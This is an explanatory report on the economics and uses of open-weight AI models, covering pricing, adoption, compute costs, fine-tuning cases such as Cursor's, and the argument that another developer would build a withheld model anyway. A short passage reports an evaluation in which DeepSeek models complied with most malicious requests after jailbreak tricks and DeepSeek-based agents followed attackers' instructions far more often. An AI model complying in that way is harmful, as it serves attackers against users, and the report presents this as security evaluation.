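Nagle and Yue also used regressions to compare open and closed models with similar benchmark scores and, in some versions, similar prices. Open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones, though the difference was not statistically significant in some versions. The result doesn't show that openness itself puts customers off, because closed models might be better in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

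Revenue is a poor measure of how useful open models are. If the price of a model falls from $1 to 10 cents and people use it three times as much, its revenue drops by 70%. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines adds nothing to the revenue figure.

### How competing hosts lower the price

Suppose it costs 20 cents to process a million tokens with an open-weight model. If one hosting company charges 60 cents, another can charge 50 and still make a profit, and a third can charge 40. The price keeps falling until it is close to the 20-cent cost of computing. Other companies can't undercut the developer of a closed model this way because they don't have the weights.

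In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Having several sellers doesn't lower the price if the developer still sets it. Nagle and Yue found five ways to buy Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Some open models may also be cheaper because they take less computing to run, but Nagle and Yue could not observe the cost of running closed models.

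Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes the success of Chinese models largely to their low prices, which it says are partly due to competition between hosts. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones in November 2026, with no clear change in the gap since 2023.

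However, this compares list prices without accounting for quality. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the best-performing model for a given cost per task. In June 2026 this was an open-weight model at 41% of the budgets considered, but by the end of October that share had fallen to 3%. Both this finding and the list-price comparison can be right, because the companies that make closed models also sell small, cheap ones. A model with cheap tokens can also be expensive to use if it needs many more of them to finish a task.

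Village's figure probably makes open models look worse than they are. An open model only very slightly behind the best closed one at every price would score zero. Village also published the figure a few days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company has its own data product to promote.

Open models can become more expensive too. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Customers can look for a cheaper host if the weights are available and the licence lets other companies sell access.

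### The estimated $24.8 billion saving

Nagle and Yue also asked how much customers could have saved by switching models. One possible switch was from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen 235B, which scored higher on GPQA (75% against 67%) and LiveCodeBench (52% against 46%). Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

They made the estimate in four steps:

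1. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher benchmark score.
2. They imagined that everyone using those closed models switched to an open alternative.
3. They multiplied the tokens by the difference in price. Depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the alternative, customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of everything they spent on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.
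4. They applied the median to the whole market for AI models sold through APIs, which they estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025. This gave a saving of $24.8 billion.

The last step assumes that OpenRouter, which handles less than 1% of the market, is typical of the rest. Nagle and Yue argue that this assumption makes their estimate conservative, because people who choose OpenRouter are probably more willing than most to try open models. But companies with strict security requirements often buy directly from a closed developer, and they may have better reasons than OpenRouter users not to switch.

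The size of the market is also uncertain. Nagle and Yue took an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and extended it to the full year by assuming exponential growth. If spending in the second half had only matched the first, the same method would give a saving of about $12 billion. Two other ways of estimating the market gave larger figures, and the highest estimate of the saving was $48.3 billion.

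The most doubtful assumption is that a higher score on one benchmark makes a model better for the customer's work. A company that uses AI to answer complaints gains little from a model that knows more physics. The calculation also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens and that switching models costs nothing.

Some of the saving doesn't require open models. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that many customers could have switched to a newer closed model that was both better and cheaper. They also estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, those users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. This is a better measure of what open models were already saving their users in 2025, although it leaves out any effect open models had on the price of closed ones.

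In the paper, Nagle and Yue describe the $24.8 billion as the value customers seem to put on everything except price and benchmark scores, which is the best way to understand it. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, goes further and presents it as money the world economy could save. He wrote that article for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and which he advises as chief economist.

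### "A third of the work"

Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer, and he takes both figures from Mozilla's own report on open-source AI.

The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for open models' share of revenue, but they put open models' share of tokens at about a fifth. The "third" may come from a later count of OpenRouter's traffic, after open models had become more popular there. The two figures don't fit together well, because if open models processed a third of the tokens and earned 4% of the money, closed models would have to cost about 12 times as much per token, but Nagle and Yue found that they cost about six times as much. If both figures come from OpenRouter, neither describes "the world's AI work",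 since OpenRouter has under 1% of the API market and no data on apps such as ChatGPT.

By mid-2026, open-weight models processed more than a third of the tokens on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, puts their share at 69.1% of the tokens that it could classify as open or closed. Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models by tokens processed in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

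If closed models still cost six times as much per token, a 69% share of tokens would give open models about 27% of OpenRouter's revenue. This rough calculation suggests that the 4% figure is badly out of date.

Tokens are also an uneven measure of work. A coding agent that reads thousands of files can use more tokens in an hour than a person uses in months of chatting, and customers tend to send bulk work like this to cheap models. Weekly figures can change quickly. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 3 August, compared with 9.17 trillion for American ones. But the American total had more than doubled since the week before.

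### Downloads and derivative models

Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 up to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported as a six-month total and CCPIT describes as the cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face's count is more reliable because it comes from the site people download from and covers all three companies in the same way.

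Chinese open models were reportedly downloaded 328 million times in August 2026, but it is unclear which platforms and models that figure includes. It is plausible if it covers only Hugging Face, where Qwen alone averaged more than 250 million downloads a month.

Chinese models seem to be downloaded more than American ones, but the size of their lead is uncertain and depends heavily on which models are counted. A Stanford analysis gave Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counted only popular newer models, gave China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also found that Chinese models had overtaken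 American ones by August 2025, and that their lead in total downloads had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026.

Download totals are a poor measure of how many people use a model such as Kimi K3. One company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test can download the same file hundreds of times. Most downloads also aren't of the models that people argue about. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese article on the Hugging Face report, says that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

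Counts of derivative models come closer to measuring what people build. According to figures quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba claims over 300,000 for Qwen, about twice as many. Many derivatives are only repackaged copies. For example, the third-largest source is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed versions of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

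Nobody has a matching count of products built on closed APIs, so surveys of developers offer a fairer comparison. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning a finished product or working system, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had little reason to exaggerate this gap.

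Developers use open models at least as widely as closed ones. Open models have a clear lead in modified versions, but not the same lead in finished products.

### Businesses that switched

Business spending has moved towards open models more slowly. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, describes the growth in spending on them as "marginal but meaningful" in IT Brew's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. He says it is too small to threaten the leading closed developers. Spending figures understate the use of open models because the models are cheaper and a company that runs its own pays for computers instead of AI access. But Scott Likens, an AI executive at the consulting firm PwC, told IT Brew that he had not seen clients using open models at scale.

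More businesses may soon switch to open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use these models more over the next year, though they could still end up using them very little. Cybernews also reports that the German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones, including in an assistant for its own consultants, but doesn't say how much SAP saved.

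The digital bank Revolut began running Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 itself in April 2026 and later moved to GLM-5.3, according to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*. GLM is now the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers, who previously used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* reports a cost of about $0.30 per million tokens, around a tenth of the price of similar commercial models.

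Revolut's engineers can still use closed models for the hardest problems. Digitalic reports that requests involving images also go to closed models, because GLM works only with text.

The claimed 90% saving may not include all the costs of cloud computing, specialist staff and monitoring, as Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out. The total bill can also fall by less than the price per token if engineers use more tokens. According to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*, Revolut had limited each engineer to $300 of Claude Code a month, but it put no limit on GLM. If engineers used five times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, the bill would fall by only half.

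Revolut also says that its engineers now spend about 60% less time writing code. But it changed the model and removed the limits on AI use at the same time, so most of the improvement may have come from removing the limits. These are the company's own figures, which it presented at a conference run by Nvidia, among other places. Nvidia sold the 56 chips that GLM runs on.

Smaller companies might find this hard to copy. GLM at first took about 14 seconds to start answering, and Revolut's staff had to work hard to cut this to 1.7 seconds. Closed models are still the normal choice for most businesses. The case for open models is strongest at companies that have a large amount of routine work and the skills to run them.

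### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons but could not measure how much each one matters. One is quality that common benchmarks don't capture. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text. A law firm that searches long contracts would have good reason to pay more for Gemini, even if the two models scored similarly on science.

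For many developers, though, running an open model is a bigger problem than its quality. When Mozilla asked developers about the challenges of using open models, 27% mentioned the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said that the models did not perform well enough.

A closed developer handles much of this and usually provides security certifications and a contract with some legal recourse. A business can get some of the same help by renting an open model from a large cloud company, but then it saves less money.

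Companies also stay with a model out of habit, and they may have spent months adjusting their instructions and software to suit it. The person who chooses the model gains little personally from saving the company money, but could take the blame if an unfamiliar model fails. Nagle and Yue compare this to the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, which gives buyers another reason for caution. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told IT Brew that Chinese models tend to perform better but that she didn't know whether to offer them to customers. Some buyers also wrongly think that a Chinese model must send their data to China, even when it runs on their own servers.

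Other concerns are better founded, because running a model locally doesn't change how it behaves. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such attacks at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness itself doesn't cause the weakness. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government has hidden a backdoor in a model, but buyers can't reliably rule one out.

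Some of these reasons may become less important. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about a fifth to more than two thirds in roughly a year, while the gap in list prices hardly changed. Better open models probably explain part of the rise, and developers may also have become more comfortable using them. Larger businesses could follow as they gain experience, but if a bank or hospital needs certifications and a responsible supplier, experience with open models won't change that.

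## What do open weights let others build?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it, put it through much longer post-training, or use its answers to train a smaller model. The cost ranges from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions, so a small team, a large company and a government can build very different things from the same weights.

### The computation needed for training

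Researchers estimate the computation for a training run with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A model does about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. These counts apply only to active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The description of *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a modified copy of the model, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion.

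Suppose a team fine-tunes a model with 50 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens. The rule gives 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so the job would take one chip about 208 hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $420. (This counts only the arithmetic. A model of this size normally needs more memory than one H100 has, so the team would divide the work between several chips.)

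The table compares this with larger jobs, using the same chip speed and price. The costs are illustrative and are not what anyone paid. The token counts for Moonshot's Kimi models come from the description of *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, a compressed version of K2, and from Willison's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

| Training job | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
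|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling into a small model (example) | 8 billion | 2 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 67 | $130 |
| Fine-tuning a larger model (example) | 50 billion | 1 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | 208 | $420 |
| Pre-training Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Further pre-training to make Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
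| A larger pre-training run (example) | – | – | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $28 million |

The last job takes about 67,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning example. Besides the final training run, developers of a new model pay for staff, data, post-training, and failed experiments. Bengio and colleagues put the total cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says it "reaches into the billions", though he gives no breakdown and is arguing for more funding for open research.

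Someone who downloads weights also benefits from the developer's data, methods and post-training, which may matter more than the computation. Pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for the larger of the Swiss universities' Apertus models. Yet Kimi K2.5 is much stronger, which suggests that Moonshot's data, methods and post-training account for most of the difference.

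Distillation is cheap for a different reason. In the first row of the table, the team trains a small model on 400,000 answers of about 5,000 tokens each. The training costs $130, but buying the answers from Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API would cost $30,000, at $15 per million tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1 model in this way and published the resulting models.

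If a team distils a closed model through an API, the provider may interfere. Konwinski reports that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently make answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after criticism. Nobody can degrade the answers this way if the team runs the teacher model on its own machines.

### Running a model the size of Kimi K3

Training compute depends on a model's active parameters, but the memory needed to run the model depends on all its parameters, because the next token could require any of the experts. At four bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

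Moonshot released K3 at about this precision, with four-bit weights and eight bits for the intermediate results of calculations, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The company took this rounding into account during post-training, so four bits is the model's normal form rather than a later compression. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. This is somewhat larger than the simple calculation suggests, probably because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Holding the model would take 20 of the same chips.

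A working system needs additional memory for the text it is processing. Before the release, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models on servers, estimated a minimum of 1,680 gigabytes. It gives a set-up with 16 of Nvidia's larger H200 chips in two connected machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient use.

Even at $2 an hour per chip, which is probably too low for this hardware, 16 chips would cost about $280,000 a year and 64 would cost $1.1 million. The computation for fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens would cost about $870, the same as 16 chips for 27 hours.

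That figure understates how hard fine-tuning is, because it leaves out memory. A common method for training all of a model's weights needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For K3, that is 45 terabytes, enough to fill about 560 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. LoRA avoids most of this, but the team still has to hold the original weights in memory.

Outsiders have made K3 easier to run. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the experts to 2.5 bits per weight, so the model fits on one machine with eight H200s. Inferact trained a small model to predict K3's next few tokens, because K3 can check tokens faster than it can generate them. On the day Moonshot published the weights, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools for running K3 and training it further. Moonshot and Nvidia helped develop these tools.

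A small team can therefore rent hardware for a few days to study or adapt K3, but it is unlikely to keep its own copy running all year. It would usually do better to fine-tune a model with a few billion parameters, or to pay a hosting company for access to K3. A company with steady work for the chips can run a large model itself, as Revolut does with GLM.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did much more than fine-tune. It had little freedom over its prices because it sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while competing with both companies' coding products (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). In March 2026 it launched a cheaper model, Composer 2, but did not acknowledge that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until others noticed. Moonshot then said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial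 partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team built on Kimi K2.5, which it chose using its own tests of coding knowledge, among other things. The team continued the model's pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. It started with passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then used passages of up to 256,000 so that the model could work with larger projects.

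Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks many times and training strengthened the behaviour that led to good results. For this, Cursor built copies of real programming environments with the same tools the model would have in the editor. It rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised the model for taking too long, especially on easy tasks.

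Cursor also used a second open-weight model, a small Qwen model, for research. It gave copies of the model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code went on to earn higher rewards. This let Cursor check the plan with little compute before using it on a model with a trillion parameters.

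Cursor's scores show how much Composer 2 improved on its base:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (requests from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The improvement is largest on Cursor's own test, which resembles the tasks and tools used in training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores less than one point higher than Moonshot reported for the original Kimi model. Cursor's training made Kimi much better at the work Cursor's customers do, which may be enough for a company that sells a code editor, but there is less evidence that it made Kimi better at programming in general.

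The extra training was expensive. Cursor's vice-president of developer education, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computation for the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). If the base accounts for the 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated above, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would take 12 million H100 hours and cost $24 million at the assumed price. This estimate is rough because the rule fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning and Cursor used newer chips. But The Decoder's description of Cursor as "a small team with smart fine-tuning" still looks misleading.

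Robinson's figure also understates what Cursor inherited. The model learned language, general knowledge and most of its programming ability during the first quarter of the computation, and Cursor's reinforcement learning could not have worked without them.

### South Korea's A.X K2

A government can pay for pre-training and still build on what other developers publish. A.X K2 is a model from South Korea's state-backed "sovereign AI" project, which aims to give the country its own foundation models. It has 688 billion parameters, with 33 billion active. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers relied partly on results published by Moonshot's Kimi team when choosing the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate pieces of text to each other. They also included a shared expert, which works on every token. Many of the model's other dimensions match DeepSeek-V3's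 published design, including 61 layers and 256 further experts, eight of which work on each token.

Using a model's published design is different from using its weights. Two developers can start the same design from different random numbers, train it on different data, and end up with unrelated weights. Using a published design saved the A.X K2 developers some experiments, but they still needed the chips, data and skill to train a very large model.

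Critics have alleged that some entrants in the Korean project copied Chinese weights. Similar designs would be weak evidence of copying, because everyone can read the same papers. A direct comparison of the weights, or training records that show a model developing from random weights, would be much better evidence. Whether a team copied weights matters to a government that wants independence, because a country that has done its own pre-training has the staff and methods to try again, while one that has only fine-tuned a foreign model may not be able to make the next one.

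### Who maintains the tools

Cursor could write much of its own software for training, but most people who run models on their own computers rely on shared tools such as llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on ordinary processors. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware and 104 model families.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to the program to see who maintained it. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the early months but about 30% by 2026. Companies and the program's core team made up the difference.

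Companies that publish model weights usually depend on others to make the models run on ordinary computers. Lee and colleagues found that, among the 69 model families that each needed at least five changes, the typical owner contributed none of them. Owners made 6.7% of these changes overall, while the core team made 34.4% and people with no known employer made 30.2%.

Hardware makers contribute more, mostly to support their own products. The program can use graphics chips from many manufacturers through a shared standard called Vulkan. By 2026, Nvidia had made about half of the changes to the Vulkan code, and at least one of those changes added a feature that works only on Nvidia's chips. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads wrote code that lets their chips run software made for Nvidia's.

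In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, which had supplied the code that converts models into llama.cpp's format. Lee and colleagues argue that this gives one company influence over which models people find and how easily they can run them, even though llama.cpp remains free.

They thought competing companies were willing to rely on Hugging Face because it was neutral. It had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. Nvidia has since agreed to buy the company. The largest maker of AI chips would then own the main site for downloading open models and employ the people who maintain a leading tool for running models on its competitors' chips.

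Still, the word "captured" in the study's title overstates its evidence. A smaller share of changes doesn't mean that fewer volunteers contribute, since the total number of changes may have grown. The study also gives no example of Hugging Face blocking or delaying a competitor's model. If Hugging Face did so, anyone could copy llama.cpp under its open-source licence and continue separately, but they would need enough skilled people to keep up with new model designs. Chinese companies alone released 16 in the six months to March 2026.

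### When new releases stop

Builders can keep using the weights they already have. This is especially valuable in research, where other people need to repeat experiments. It is one reason *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) included an open-weight model when it tested whether models could imitate Korean survey respondents.

A commercial product has to keep improving, and a company with enough money can improve one a lot without a new base model. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 using the same Kimi K2.5 weights, and 85% of the computation went into Cursor's own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Repeating the further pre-training that turned K2 into K2.5 would take about $4 million of computation at the assumed price, plus the cost of data and staff, which many large companies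 could afford.

A small team would be in more trouble if new open releases stopped. If it spends $420 fine-tuning each release, it benefits from improvements that cost the developer millions. It could keep its old model, but it could not pay for such improvements itself and might have to go back to buying access to a closed model.

Builders also have little chance of recreating the model they build on if its developer has stopped publishing. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the size, sources and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. A company using K3 can test how the model behaves, but it cannot check the training data or repeat the training with better data.

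A developer can also keep publishing weights but change the terms. Moonshot's licence for K3, for example, is stricter than its licence for K2. Willison reports that companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must reach an agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 or anything derived from it commercially. A company that already uses K2 can keep its old terms only if it doesn't upgrade.

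Having several suppliers makes all of this less risky. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduced another family of open-source models in November, unrelated to Kimi K2. Its developers report that the largest, with 375 billion parameters, ranks first or second among open-weight models on most of their coding and agent tests, though it is weaker at expert science. A builder that switches base models has to repeat its training, but it can reuse its data, tests and training environments, which may be worth more in the long run than any one set of weights.

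Open weights spread the ability to run and adapt models much more widely than the ability to make new ones. Builders still depend on the few developers that pre-train models, though less than API customers do, because nobody can take away the model they already have. Cursor has since tried to end this dependence. By June 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company, Cursor was training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times the computation of its earlier ones, as The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports. Most companies that build on open weights have no owner with that much computing power.

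## If one developer holds back, will another build it anyway?

Few developers can pre-train a strong model, but there may still be enough of them that no single one's decision matters. People often make this argument when a developer considers withholding a dangerous model or not building it at all. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Other developers are able to build the model.
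2. They want to build it.
3. They will finish it at the same time whatever the first developer does.
4. They will release it at least as openly as the first developer would have.
5. So the first developer's restraint changes nothing.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and keeps it private. A rival finishes an equally good one in July and sells access to it, and a third company publishes the weights of a similar model the following March. The public still had to wait six months to use such a model and 14 months to download one. It is much easier to defend the claim that someone will eventually build a model than the claim that someone will publish it within months, and concluding that holding back makes no difference would require an even stronger claim.

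### Glover and the weapons scientist

The argument is older than AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist considering a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could offer the same excuse. Most people would reject it from a killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if we judge actions only by their consequences, as Glover does.

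Glover doesn't think the common reply "What if everyone did the same?" defeats the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because the answer depends on how we describe the action. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if every scientist took such a job only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, nothing would change.

Glover thinks looking at side effects is more promising. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people start selling a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. But he accepts that side effects will not always be enough. An unknown scientist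 with a large family and no other job offers might change very little by refusing, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could change a lot. A leading AI company is more like Russell, because competitors, employees and governments all notice what it does.

Glover also discusses harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An election is different, because an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning easily has no effect on the result.

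Each AI developer that hurries brings dangerous abilities forward a little, and these small effects add up. Publishing weights is different, because once anyone can download a model with some dangerous ability, a second model with the same ability adds much less risk. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a much better excuse for the second company to publish than for the first.

*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, explains that on Glover's view, an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Some people instead follow a principle that Glover takes from the Russian novelist Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover worries that this puts a person's own moral purity ahead of the people affected. A developer who accepts Solzhenitsyn's principle has a reason to hold back even if all four premises are true. For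 everyone else, the argument depends on whether those premises are true.

### Who is able to build it

At least 12 companies could plausibly build a model that another developer chose not to build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the most capable public models in late 2026. Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi had also released strong models that year, and the best open-weight models were only months behind the most capable ones.

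Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out universities and most start-ups, but not large technology companies or governments. Computing power alone isn't enough, since Apertus took about as much to train as Kimi K2.5 but is much weaker.

A developer can also lose the ability to keep up. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. The same article cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between its major releases, now roughly six months, could grow to more than a year if it lost all access to computing abroad. Developers who could build a withheld model this year may therefore be less able to do so next year, depending partly on government policy on chips.

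Developers clearly want to build more capable models, but it is less clear that they should. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that AI is "not clearly an 'arms race'", because going fast may not be good even for the people doing it. A company that is mistaken about its own interests will still build the model, so the prediction that another developer will build it anyway could still be right. But the company might stop if someone convinced it that it was mistaken, so its behaviour isn't inevitable.

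### How quickly training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so more organisations can afford to build a given model over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that the computation needed to catch up with an existing model might fall 60-fold in a year.

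These estimates have very different implications. The table applies them to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming the price of computing stays the same.

| How fast the computation needed falls | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | $55 million | $30 million |
| Halves every eight months | $35 million | $13 million |
| Halves every five months | $19 million | $3.6 million |
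| Falls 60-fold a year | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

After two years, large companies could still be the only organisations able to follow in the first row, while a group of students could do so in the last. The highest estimate is also about catching up with a level that some model has already reached, so it can include savings from training on a stronger model's answers. Those savings are available only if another developer has already built the stronger model.

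Cheaper training doesn't bring everyone to the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives everyone, including the leaders, better performance for the same money.

If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company with $10 million can build a model that used to cost $100 million. But a company with $1 billion can build one that would have cost $10 billion, which nobody has built before. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers who spend most on computing will probably be the first to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones, and that others will gain those abilities later. Falling costs are therefore a good reason to expect that someone will eventually match any given model, but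 a weak reason to expect a match for the newest one within months.

### How long followers took in the past

Three well-known models show how much the delay can vary. All three closed models came from OpenAI.

| Closed model | Announced | Open counterpart | Weights released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, by two Brown University graduates | 22 August 2019 | 6 months |
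| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, for approved researchers only | 3 May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | BLOOM, by an international group of researchers | 12 July 2022 | 25 months |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4 months |

GPT-2 seems to support the argument that restraint is futile, although one developer did hold back. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built their copy with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it before OpenAI released its own largest version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had already trained a model of the same size and announced in June 2019 that he would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and wrote that he didn't want to undermine an early attempt to set a norm of caution. Glover had this kind of influence on colleagues in mind, though in this case it delayed a public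 copy by only about two months.

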